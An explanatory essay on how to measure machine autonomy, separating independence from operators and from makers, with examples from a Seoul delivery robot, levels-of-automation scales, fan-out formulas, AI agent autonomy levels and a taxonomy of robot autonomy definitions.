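# Measuring How Far Machines Act Without Their Designers, Programmers and Operators

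## Which people a machine can act without

Machine autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input. Engineers use the idea to rank delivery robots, aircraft and cars, armed forces use it to sort weapons, and philosophers use it to ask whether a robot could deserve blame. Their rankings often disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from an unstated choice about which people's input counts. One machine might run for a month with nobody at the controls, following rules that its programmers wrote one by one. Another might wait for a person's approval before every move but work out its moves from experience, in ways its programmers did not foresee. The first machine ranks higher if only the operator's input counts, and the second ranks higher if only the programmers' input does.

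The people a machine can act without fall into four roles. A designer chooses the machine's body, sensors and motors, and a programmer writes or trains its software. Both do most of their work before the machine goes into use, so the term "makers" covers both. An operator directs or supervises the machine, or can stop it, during runtime, which is the period when the machine is switched on and acting. A commander, a role that comes from the armed forces, decides whether to use the machine, where, and for what purpose.

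### The people around one delivery robot

Dilly is a robot that carries groceries through part of Seoul's Gangnam District. Woowa Brothers, the company behind the South Korean delivery platform Baemin, builds and runs it.

The robot's designers made decisions before it reached the street that affect the whole of each delivery, and nobody remakes them along the way. Korean certification rules limited the previous model, which weighed more than 100 kilograms, to 10 kilometres an hour, according to 전 (2026), in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*. The designers then replaced the plastic shell with a light foam. The new model weighs less than 100 kilograms and can travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour, as Ko (2026), in *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*, also reported. Kim Byung-oh, who heads the company's robotics laboratory, described two smaller changes in an interview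 with 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*. A rear camera now covers a former blind spot, and the motor holds the robot still before the brake engages, because the clank of the old brake could startle pedestrians.

Dilly's earlier software had separate parts for perception, route planning and control, and programmers had to revise one of them for each new kind of traffic situation. *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증* (류, 2026), a report from a company conference, says each round of revision and testing took three to four weeks. Woowa Brothers is now moving to a single model that learns the whole driving task from recorded data. Programmers are still needed to choose the data it learns from. About 82 per cent of the video had come from the busiest tenth of the roads, so they changed the collection system to favour back alleys and unexpected events, and the share of roads with driving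 data rose from 13.7 to 28.2 per cent. Simulated drives test changed code at four every morning. An AI tool picks out the change that probably caused an error, and a person makes the final judgement.

The remote operator takes over at runtime. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. Operators once had to watch every robot continuously, but the monitoring system now gives them a specific task only when a robot needs help. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level.

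In a grocery service, managers and customers do the work of a military commander. Managers set the delivery radius (about 2.5 kilometres) and the hours (14 a day), and the customer supplies the address. The role is more distinct in armed forces. The computer scientist Thomas Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012), describes a chain in which politicians set overall tasks, commanders turn them into orders, and soldiers carry the orders out, sometimes with very little room for interpretation. Commanders make most of their decisions before runtime. A commander who can recall the machine mid-mission is also an operator for that purpose.

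Woowa Brothers' best-known figure concerns only one of these people, the remote operator. By the company's count, the robots cover 99.2 per cent of their travel distance without human intervention. The headline of Lee's article gives this as 99.2 per cent of journeys, which is a different quantity. If an operator took over for 16 metres of every two-kilometre trip, the robots would still drive 99.2 per cent of the distance alone, but they would complete no journey without help. Real interventions presumably occur on only some trips, but we can't work out how many from the distance figure. The figure also leaves out the handover, for which the customer has to come down to the ground floor.

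Operators can also be hard to see. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks among delivery robots in two Seoul districts, without naming the companies. Field operators in casual clothes walked behind robots that appeared to find their own way. The operators carried smartphones and controllers and were ready to correct a route or a speed. In the mornings they drove the robots by hand to their waiting positions. "Developers aren't here—just us," one of them said. Shop staff loaded the food and divided orders that were too large for one robot. The study shows that a passer-by who sees nobody at the controls has weak grounds for concluding that no operator is present. It cannot show how common such arrangements are, because it covered only two weeks in two state-supported test districts, and it is no evidence about Dilly.

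### Four choices before any score

Autonomy is always independence from someone, in some task, over some period. *Autonomy*, a 2020 University of Queensland guide by law researchers, argues that technical features alone can never make a system autonomous, because the word describes a relation between the system and a human. Before measuring autonomy, an assessor therefore has to decide which function to assess, over what period, which people's absence counts, and what the result will be used for.

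The function has to be named before a machine can be called autonomous. In the Queensland researchers' example, a simple autopilot that holds course and altitude gives an aircraft autonomy in flight. A system that plots a route around obstacles adds autonomy in navigation, and automatic landing adds another function, while people still refuel and load the aircraft. There is no clear point at which the aircraft as a whole becomes autonomous. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, goes further and calls the word meaningless until the speaker names the task. His example is a self-driving car, which drives itself from one place to another, but a person still picks the destination.

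Now suppose that the aircraft carries weapons, flies its whole route alone and fires only when an operator presses a button. It needs an operator to fire but not to navigate, so the two functions need separate scores. Calling the aircraft "autonomous" would suggest that it chooses when to shoot, and calling it "remote-controlled" would mislead anyone working out how many pilots the mission needs. "Semi-autonomous" is no better, because it would also describe an aircraft that a pilot steers by hand but that fires by itself.

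The period over which human intervention is counted usually starts when the machine is activated. Under the US military's definition, a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated", it can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator, so anything people did before activation does not count. Human Rights Watch (2023) found this definition largely unchanged between the directives of 2012 and 2023. When the period ends also affects whether a machine counts as acting without its programmers. A Dilly delivery takes about 25 minutes, and a programmer is unlikely to change the software in that time. Over two months, programmers working at the pace of the company's older method could have revised it twice.

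A machine's independence from its operators and its independence from its makers are separate quantities. An operator who does nothing during a task has contributed nothing to it at runtime, so an assessor can count interventions. Makers are nearly always absent at runtime, but this proves very little, because their decisions remain in the machine. For makers, the useful measure is how much of the machine's behaviour they left unspecified before runtime. Public labels tend to report only independence from operators. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) described a new machine from the American firm Coco Robotics as fully autonomous, in contrast to robots that rely on remote human drivers. The label did not indicate how much of the robot's behaviour the programmers had fixed.

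How many of these people to include depends on the purpose of the assessment. A manager working out how many remote operators to hire can ignore the makers, but an accident investigator has to consider them. The GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* describes two delivery-robot crashes two days apart. In the first, three internal sensors failed at the same moment and the glass of a bus shelter was hard to see; in the second, poor visibility combined with human error. Knowing how much of the driving the operator did would not explain either crash. Military lawyers also have to consider commanders, because the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let "commanders and operators" exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

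Applied to Dilly, the choices produce quite different answers for the same machine:

| Function | Time window | Whose absence counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on the street | The service so far | Remote operator | No intervention over 99.2% of the distance |
| Driving on the street | Several months | Programmers | Dependent: they choose the training data and revise the software |
| Choosing the destination | One delivery | Customer | Dependent: the customer gives the address |
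| Handing over the order | One delivery | Customer | Dependent: the customer comes down to collect it |

### A yes-or-no test and the thermostat

A simpler approach is to ask whether each machine is autonomous or not. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) does this with an often-cited definition, meant to separate software agents from ordinary programs. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it will sense later.

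As intended, the definition excludes ordinary programs. A payroll program takes in data and prints results, but it fails the definition on two counts, because its results do not normally change what it takes in next and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A spell checker run on a finished document usually fails too, but one that corrects text as someone types might pass.

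A thermostat also meets Franklin and Graesser's definition. It senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it will sense next. They accepted the thermostat and the bacterium as borderline cases of the kind any definition has. They conceded that the resulting class was "too large to be useful" and proposed dividing it by further properties such as learning, mobility and communication.

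The thermostat shows two gaps in the test for anyone who wants to rank machines. The test has no degrees, so a thermostat and a human being get the same result. It also doesn't measure how much a machine can do. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz note in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that a thermostat needs no human input but can produce hardly any interesting behaviour. Hellström makes the same observation about the landmine, which led him to propose "autonomous power", a measure of how much an agent can do on its own.

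The other gap is that the definition requires an agent to have its "own agenda" without settling whether goals set by its makers count against its independence. Franklin and Graesser allow that someone else may have designed an agent's goals into it, as happens with all software agents. A thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees because a person set the dial and an engineer built the switch, so one could equally call the agenda theirs. Hellström raises this objection but does not resolve it. He doubts that anyone can define an "own agenda" without relying on equally human notions such as free will.

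### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Another way to sort machines is by sophistication, and Scharre reports a common usage with three grades. "Automatic" machines give simple mechanical responses, like a toaster, a tripwire or an old thermostat. "Automated" machines follow more complex rules, and his examples are the programmable thermostat and the self-driving car. Some speakers reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways that nobody could have predicted directly from the code, such as a robot that taught itself to walk or a thermostat that learns a household's habits.

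Scharre points out that no sharp technical line separates the three grades, and people disagree about where a given system belongs. Goodrich and colleagues describe another common way to draw the boundary, in which automation means following a fixed pattern of action and autonomy means responding to changes in the surroundings. A toaster that runs for a set time is automated, while one that senses how brown the bread has become is autonomous. By that standard, even the old mechanical thermostat, which belongs to the lowest grade in the usage Scharre describes, has some autonomy because it responds to the room.

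The three words also rank machines by complexity, which Scharre treats as independent of their relation to a human controller and of the kind of decision they take over. As Woowa Brothers replaces separate hand-designed parts of its robot Dilly with one learned model, Dilly moves from "automated" towards "autonomous" in this vocabulary, but the operator's workload need not change. Lee reports a fall in interventions, but that is a separate fact, and the company credits its gains in delivery performance to changes in the monitoring system. The vocabulary is no more settled for weapons, where the stakes are higher. In July 2026 Just Security published a complaint that the term "autonomous weapons" still had no agreed meaning.

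### The autonomy of machines and of persons

Philosophers and lawyers used the word "autonomy" long before engineers did. It comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and in this older sense an autonomous being sets and follows its own rules of conduct. Medical ethics relies on this idea when it protects a patient's right to make informed decisions about treatment. The Queensland researchers note that even an adult can fall short of this standard because of confusion, illness or financial pressure. The engineering standard is much lower. A machine has autonomy in a task if it can sense its surroundings and act towards a goal without real-time help, even though other people chose the goal.

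The two senses conflict in arguments about whether robots can be moral agents. The philosopher John Sullins recounts Selmer Bringsjord's argument that robots do only what they are programmed to do. Bringsjord's laboratory programmed a robot named PERI to either hold a globe, representing a good act, or drop it, representing a bad one. Either way, human-written code determined the outcome. Bringsjord argues that a random element could make PERI's behavior surprising without making PERI free. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry also shape human choices, so a test of moral agency strict enough to exclude PERI may exclude all humans too.

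That reply counts against requiring a will free of outside causes. It does not show that people are related to their upbringing in the way PERI is related to its code, and Bringsjord could fairly ask for more argument on that point. Someone assessing a machine can leave the dispute open, because flight records can show whether an operator touched the controls during a flight. But a record of flights without intervention is not evidence that the aircraft governs itself in the moral sense.

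### Whom the main proposals name

Sullins is unusually explicit about which people a robot must be autonomous from. In the abstract of *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins, 2006), the first requirement for robot moral agency is significant autonomy from "any programmers or operators of the machine". The body of a later version adds users.

Hellström says only that the agent acts "on its own", in a definition he calls purposely vague. His examples mostly concern independence from the operator. He says Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships against missiles, may "decide by itself" in the sense that no operator has to press the button. But he also counts the ability to learn from experience towards autonomous power, and notes that learning can put a robot's behaviour partly beyond its developers' control. Either reading fits his text, so anyone who applies the measure has to say whether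 they mean independence from the operator or from the developers.

Most engineering scales consider only the operator. As Goodrich and colleagues explain, the engineer Thomas Sheridan's levels, which many later scales resemble, specify who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting a behaviour. They assume the machine is capable of the behaviour. The Queensland researchers also measure autonomy against real-time interaction with a human operator. The 2023 US directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which excludes the programmer and the commander who gives the order but never works the controls. A machine can therefore reach the top of a scale that considers only the operator even if its makers fixed all its responses in advance.

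## Scoring independence from the operator

Engineers have two main ways to measure a machine's independence from its operator. They assign it a level on an ordered scale according to which decisions and actions the operator keeps, or they time how long it can work before it needs attention again.

### Ten ways to share a decision

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulators from a distance. Its ten levels of automation run from a person who does everything to a computer that ignores the person. The table paraphrases the levels as worded in *Autonomy*, a page of an online survey of human–robot interaction, and sets them beside three coarser grades from the debate about weapons.

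| Level | Who does what | Human's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything without help | In the loop |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | The computer shortlists a few options | In the loop |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option | In the loop |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation once the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in time | On the loop |
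| 7 | The computer acts and always reports afterwards | Out of the loop |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports only when asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | The computer acts and reports only if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

Bonnie Docherty set out the three grades for Human Rights Watch in 2012. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot act until the human starts the action, "on the loop" if the human can abort it, and "out of the loop" if no human action is involved. The grades only roughly match the ten levels. For example, an operator who receives a level 7 report while the machine is still acting may have time to stop it, and would then be on the loop.

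The ten levels represent fewer than ten degrees of independence from the operator. From level 2 to level 4 the computer gives more specific advice, but the person still makes the choice and carries it out. From level 7 to level 10 the person has no part in the decision, and the levels differ only in how much he or she finds out. A manager working out how many staff a machine needs can therefore treat levels 7 to 10 as equal, but the differences matter for whether an operator would notice a fault, because a person who gets no information from the machine has no reason to step in.

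### One machine, four scores

A single level also has to cover a whole task, but in most tasks the division of work between people and machines varies from one part to another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic.

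The example here is a drone that searches for people in the sea and drops a life raft to them. Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe choosing and acting, so they fit only loosely with the first two functions, which the table scores in plain words.

| Function | What the drone does | What the operator does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Flies the search pattern and points its camera | Nothing | Fully automatic |
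| Analysing information | Marks warm shapes on the image | Judges which shapes are people | Partly automatic |
| Deciding | Recommends one place to drop the raft | Approves or refuses | Level 5 |
| Acting | Flies there, releases the raft and reports | Nothing | Level 7 |

No single level would describe this drone well, just as no single label suited the armed aircraft that flies alone but fires only on command. Averaging the four scores would not solve the problem, because the levels are ranks and the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 8 to 9. The same online survey cites Miller and Parasuraman's warning that such scales work best when applied to each subtask, and that a level for a whole system is an average over its tasks.

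Separate scores also show the effect of a design change. Suppose the coastguard lets the drone release the raft unless the operator objects within 30 seconds. Only the decision score changes, from 5 to 6, but the drone can now release the raft even if the operator has left the desk, because silence counts as consent.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Researchers have returned to the idea of levels to describe AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that take actions in an environment, such as browsing the web or running code, to meet a user's request. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to run without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role.

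Their running example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the work with the agent, perhaps analysing the data while the agent reads reports, and can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a *consultant*, who comments on the plan and the sources but may be unable to edit the work directly. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a password or consent for an important action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise change what the agent does.

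Feng and colleagues use the word "operator" only for the first of their five user roles. In the wider sense of the word, users in all five roles are operators, including the observer, who has an off-switch. The user may also be another AI agent, so a level 5 score does not necessarily mean that a human was watching.

The agent's model and tools are the same at all five levels of the example. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each step, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

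They also propose a test called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help and scores level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals and refusals, as at level 4, then advice, as at level 3, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. The agent's final level reflects the least user involvement it needed to pass.

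This procedure makes the score depend on capability again. Suppose an agent completes 70 per cent of the tasks alone and 90 per cent with approvals. It scores level 5 if the threshold is 70 per cent and level 4 if the threshold is 85 per cent, although its design hasn't changed. Easier tasks would also raise its score without a change in design. An assisted evaluation is useful for showing how much help an agent needs to meet a given standard, but this can differ from how much help its developers designed it to seek.

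Organisations have begun to attach rules to these levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about such rules, which is that a level 5 agent that can earn money unaided poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. The approval may also offer little protection, since they warn that disengaged users can start approving requests without checking them.

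Users may also fail to act when they should. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. An assessor who only counted takeovers would have credited the agent with independence in those cases, when the user had missed a problem.

### Timing the operator's attention

Time-based measures replace the question of who decides with the question of how long the operator can look away. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the observation that a robot's performance usually declines after its user stops attending to it. Neglect time is the time that passes before performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working well again. Together they give the attention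 demand, the fraction of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

A car that a person drives in the ordinary way has almost no neglect time, so its attention demand is close to 1. Fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can run at once, is the inverse:

fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

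A robot that needs half a minute of attention for every 9.5 minutes it works alone has an attention demand of 0.5 / 10, or 0.05, and a fan-out of 20. A robot that needs two minutes for every eight alone has an attention demand of 2 / 10, or 0.2, and a fan-out of 5. An operator spends three minutes of each hour on the first robot and twelve on the second.

Mixed teams need a slightly different calculation. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) call a team feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. One operator could just manage four of each of the two robots above. While one of the half-minute robots works alone for 9.5 minutes, the operator spends 1.5 minutes on the other three and eight minutes on the four two-minute robots, which fills the time exactly.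 Adding another robot of either kind would make the team infeasible.

The formula can also be used to estimate attention demand from a staffing figure. Woowa Brothers claims that one person can oversee more than 20 Dilly delivery robots, which implies an average attention demand below 0.05 per robot if that person keeps all of them working. The earlier figure of two or three robots per operator would imply a demand between 0.33 and 0.5 if those operators were fully occupied.

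### Why operators manage fewer robots than the formula allows

Crandall and colleagues derive fan-out for identical, independent robots and call it an upper bound. They count robots as independent when no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Two delivery robots that block each other in an alley would not be independent.

The simple formula also assumes that attending to one robot takes the same time however many others there are. In practice, an operator has to work out which robot needs help, then recall where it was going and what went wrong. Crandall and colleagues note that performance may keep falling during this switch, so the operator has to return before the neglect time has run out. Olsen and Goodrich add that an operator can remember the situations of only a limited number of robots.

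Neglect time and interaction time are averages, and the calculation works only if the robots need help one after another. If three of the 20 robots stop at the same moment, two of them must wait. The calculation also assumes that the operator never rests and that there is enough work for every robot. If there are only two targets to reach, sending ten robots achieves no more than sending two.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the idea in simulated mazes. Eight people at a time, each with 18 robots to direct, raced for prize money to find ten hidden targets. A "simple" robot drove straight towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot could get around small obstacles, and a "plan" robot could see its immediate surroundings and plan a path through them. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress at any moment.

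| Robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, low-resolution display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

More capable robots freed more of the operator's attention, as the formula predicts. But the same planning robot scored 5.11 in a cluttered maze and 9.09 in a more open one, and its score in the cluttered maze fell to 3.97 when the operator had to scroll around a low-resolution display. Fan-out therefore depends on the robot, the task and the control screen. Woowa Brothers' new monitoring system could likewise explain some of the rise in robots per operator, even if the robots drove no better.

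Slower robots also score higher. When Olsen and Wood cut the speed of the simple robot from 9 units to 3, its fan-out rose from 0.89 to 2.54, because the robot took longer to run into things. At the higher speed, the operators could not keep even one robot moving all the time. The slower robot was no more capable, so reports of fan-out also need a measure of how well the team did the job.

The speed trials also gave some evidence that switching between robots takes effort. As the bounce robots slowed down and operators ran more of them at once, the calculated effort for each interaction rose from about 2.5 to 3.5. Running twenty robots may therefore take more than twenty times the attention of running one.

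Measuring a robot by itself does not solve these problems. Olsen and Wood first placed robots at random in a maze and timed how long each ran before it got stuck. These times were consistently longer than in real use, because users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, and often did not trust a robot to sort out small problems. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which ends when the robot stops making progress or the user gives a new command. Activity time fitted their data better, but a nervous operator lowers a good robot's score.

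### What a high score leaves out

A machine can take on more work without leaving the person less to do. A single line from "the person does everything" to "the computer decides everything" misses this because it treats the total work as fixed. Adding software that marks warm shapes to the rescue drone, for example, gives the machine more to do, but the operator still judges every shape and may now get through more images in an hour. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An operator who no longer steers may instead have the work of monitoring.

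Levels also leave out how hard the task is. A drone that drops a raft on a calm bay and one that does it in a storm can both be at level 5.

Very simple devices can also get a perfect score. Besides the thermostat, the educational website *Robotics Through Science Fiction* gives the example of the centrifugal governor, which controlled steam engines without human intervention. For that one function, a governor belongs at the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Its attention demand is close to zero, so by the formula one attendant could look after a practically unlimited number. The score is correct because the governor doesn't need an operator, but it doesn't measure how much the device can do.

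### The advice to abandon levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy. It called the levels "counter-productive" and recommended dropping them, even though it thought the armed forces were using too little autonomy.

Part of the objection was that a vehicle does not stay at one level. It can be at several levels at once, because some of the functions running during a mission are delegated to the computer and others are not. The division also changes between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing. The task force thought that Sheridan meant his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given moment, and that planners had misread them as a development roadmap in which each level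 was a harder target than the one below.

The task force also said that levels focused designers on the computer when they should have considered the computer and its operator together. It said the resulting machines performed specific functions but handled surprises badly, and the services added people to compensate. It reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol of unmanned aircraft, though it attributed this to demand that had outgrown the system's designed capacity. The number is a useful check on fan-out, which counts only the operator's attention and would miss most of a support crew that size.

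The Defense Science Board proposed asking three questions about each design instead of assigning it a level. Designers would ask which functions the computer performs for each user, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, how that division changes during the mission, and what the system gives up in return. For example, software tuned for expected conditions might cope worse with unexpected ones. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing to industry, repeated the recommendation. The framework can help a team design an aircraft, but it cannot rank two finished aircraft by operator independence because it produces no score.

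Supporters of levels have mostly defended them as design tools. Designers had traditionally given each task entirely to the person or the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes researchers' original hope for the middle of the scale, that sharing a task would keep operators involved and aware of what was happening. The engineer David Kaber later conceded that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but argued for refining the scales instead of discarding them. His reasons, which Jamieson and Skraaning list and dispute in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, were that levels are convenient, that researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and that the car industry has adopted a set for driving automation.

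Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a convenient model is of little use if it predicts badly, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They re-examined a well-known review of 18 experiments and found that only four had used participants other than students. Those four gave little support for the idea that an operator's performance, workload or awareness changes predictably with the level of automation. In their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, more automation had no consistent effect on performance or workload, and awareness improved.

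This evidence is a bigger problem for people who want to choose a level to get a particular performance from the operator than for people who only want to record who did what. "The drone waited for approval before dropping the raft" can be accurate even if it can't be used to predict how alert the operator was.

Airline experience challenges levels as descriptions more directly. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had adopted rigidly defined levels of cockpit automation and later abandoned them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids independently, in combinations that do not form a single scale. Scoring each function separately, as in the drone example, would fit such a cockpit better. But Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the finer the description, the closer it comes to a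 separate account of every situation, with no general rule for designers. That drawback matters less to an assessor scoring one machine than to a designer, though the assessor will find it harder to say which of two machines is more independent when each scores higher on a different function.

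## Scoring independence from the designer and programmer

No machine is entirely independent of its makers, because they give it its sensors, motors and software. But machines differ in maker independence, which is how much of their behaviour the makers did not decide in advance.

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, lists three aspects of autonomy that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished: how far internal mechanisms shape a system's response to its surroundings, how far the system generated those mechanisms itself, and whether it can modify them from within. A lift controller that stores calls from several floors and answers them in order has internal mechanisms that shape its response, but engineers designed them and the controller cannot change them.

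Researchers disagree about how much a machine's origin should count. *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) found that the difference between artificial and biological agents tends to seem smaller under definitions based on behaviour, but is absolute under definitions based on how a system is constituted. Ranking machines requires a behavioural definition, because every built machine fails the constitutive standard and so cannot be ranked by it.

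### Two definitions that name the makers

Sullins sets three requirements for a robot to be a moral agent. It must have significant autonomy from its programmers and operators. People must have no way to explain its behaviour except by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm. It must also behave in a way that makes sense only if it has a responsibility to another moral agent, as a robot nurse might have to a patient. Sullins does not require real beliefs or free will, and a robot can meet all three requirements without being a person.

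Sullins's autonomy requirement names both programmers and operators, but Sullins tests it by asking whether any other agent or user has direct control of the machine. A remotely controlled robot fails. Programmers rarely have direct control at runtime, so they hardly affect the result. Sullins accepts that computer viruses pass this test, even though a virus may do exactly what its programmer wrote. The test therefore measures independence from operators.

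In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts, the inputs from its sensors. By this definition, a robot vacuum that follows a floor plan loaded at the factory has less autonomy than one that learns where the furniture stands and where dirt collects. They accept that an agent needs some built-in knowledge at the start, when it has no experience to draw on.

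The definition works only if relying on percepts means learning from them. A thermostat relies on its sensor constantly, but its designer chose the entire rule that connects the temperature to the heating. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) makes this requirement explicit, describing an autonomous agent, in the usual AI and robotics sense, as one that perceives, acts without an external operator, and learns from experience.

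### How rarely researchers mean the makers

*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers from two conferences and two journals on human–robot interaction. In 238 of them, autonomy was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 16 mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising related work, and 11 discussed only human autonomy. The remaining 235 stated or implied a definition. Of these, 178 (about 76 per cent) defined autonomy by how little the operator did, and 18 (about 8 per cent) by how much of the robot's behaviour was not specified before runtime.

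These counts involve some judgement, because more than half of the definitions were implied. Four researchers agreed on a procedure by classifying 40 of the papers together, but each of the other 460 usually had only one annotator. Even so, a few dozen mistakes would not close a gap of 178 to 18. The proportions may differ in other fields, since research on human–robot interaction is concerned with the people who use robots.

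Kim and colleagues sorted the definitions into six forms of autonomy. A paper could count under more than one.

| Form | What it measures | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little the operator does at runtime | A robot vacuum cleans a room without help | 178 |
| Shared | How far the operator and the robot both work towards a goal at runtime | A person carries a robot vacuum from room to room, and it cleans each one | 49 |
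| Cognitive | How much the robot reasons, decides or learns | A robot finds another way to handle an object when its preset goal fails | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How much of the behaviour nobody specified before runtime | A robot receives a destination and finds the route | 18 |
| Physical | How much physical action the robot takes | A drone recharges itself and keeps flying | 4 |
| Intentional | How far the robot pursues a goal that it represents internally | A game-playing robot picks moves that improve its chance of winning | 3 |

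Operational autonomy is the same as operator independence, and non-deterministic autonomy is close to maker independence. A robot can have a lot of one form of autonomy and little of another. For example, a robot whose makers specify in detail how it should reach a certain place may pursue that goal steadily at runtime. It would then have high intentional autonomy but low non-deterministic autonomy.

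The name "non-deterministic" can mislead, because in computing a deterministic program is one that always gives the same output for the same input. Many route planners are deterministic in this sense, yet a robot that uses one has high non-deterministic autonomy as Kim and colleagues define it, because nobody wrote out its route beforehand.

### From a scripted route to a learned policy

Kim and colleagues illustrate the idea with two robots. One follows a script that tells it to move forward one metre, turn left, and move forward another metre. The other has only a goal and works out its own path. A useful third case is a robot with a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that comes from training on data or from trial and error.

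Suppose all three robots are heading for the same door when a van parks across the pavement. The scripted robot stops or hits the van, because it has no instructions for vans. The planner marks the pavement as blocked and searches its map for the way round with the lowest total penalty, using penalties that its makers assigned to distance, kerbs and crossings. Nobody wrote the detour, but a programmer with the same map and penalties could calculate it. The third robot's neural network turns the camera image straight into steering. Its makers chose the training data and decided what counted as good driving, but nobody wrote the rule that connects this image to that turn.

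If the makers freeze the network before release, its rule is as fixed as the planner's when the robot is in use. Whether the network scores higher than the planner on maker independence depends on what "specified" means. It scores higher if "specified" means that a person wrote the rule down, because its makers specified less in that sense. But if the word means that the rule was fixed before runtime, the two score the same, and only a machine that learns in use would score higher.

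| Robot | What the makers settled | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted route | Every move | Nothing |
| Route planner | The search method and the costs | The route |
| Frozen learned policy | The training data, the objective and the design of the network | The route, and the details of the rule, which training filled in before release |
| Policy that learns in use | The objective, the learning method and the starting policy | The route, and later changes to the rule |

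Woowa Brothers' move from hand-designed software to a single learned model takes its robot Dilly from the second row towards the third. Dilly would reach the fourth row only if each robot's own deliveries changed how it drove without a new software release from the company.

### Counting branches, situations and changes

Kim and colleagues concede that it "remains unclear" how anyone could measure non-deterministic autonomy. They mention three possible measures: the number of "if" statements in the code, the variety of environments the robot might run in, and the sophistication of the processes that select its actions. They add that, whichever measure an assessor used, the programming would still determine what the robot did in a given context.

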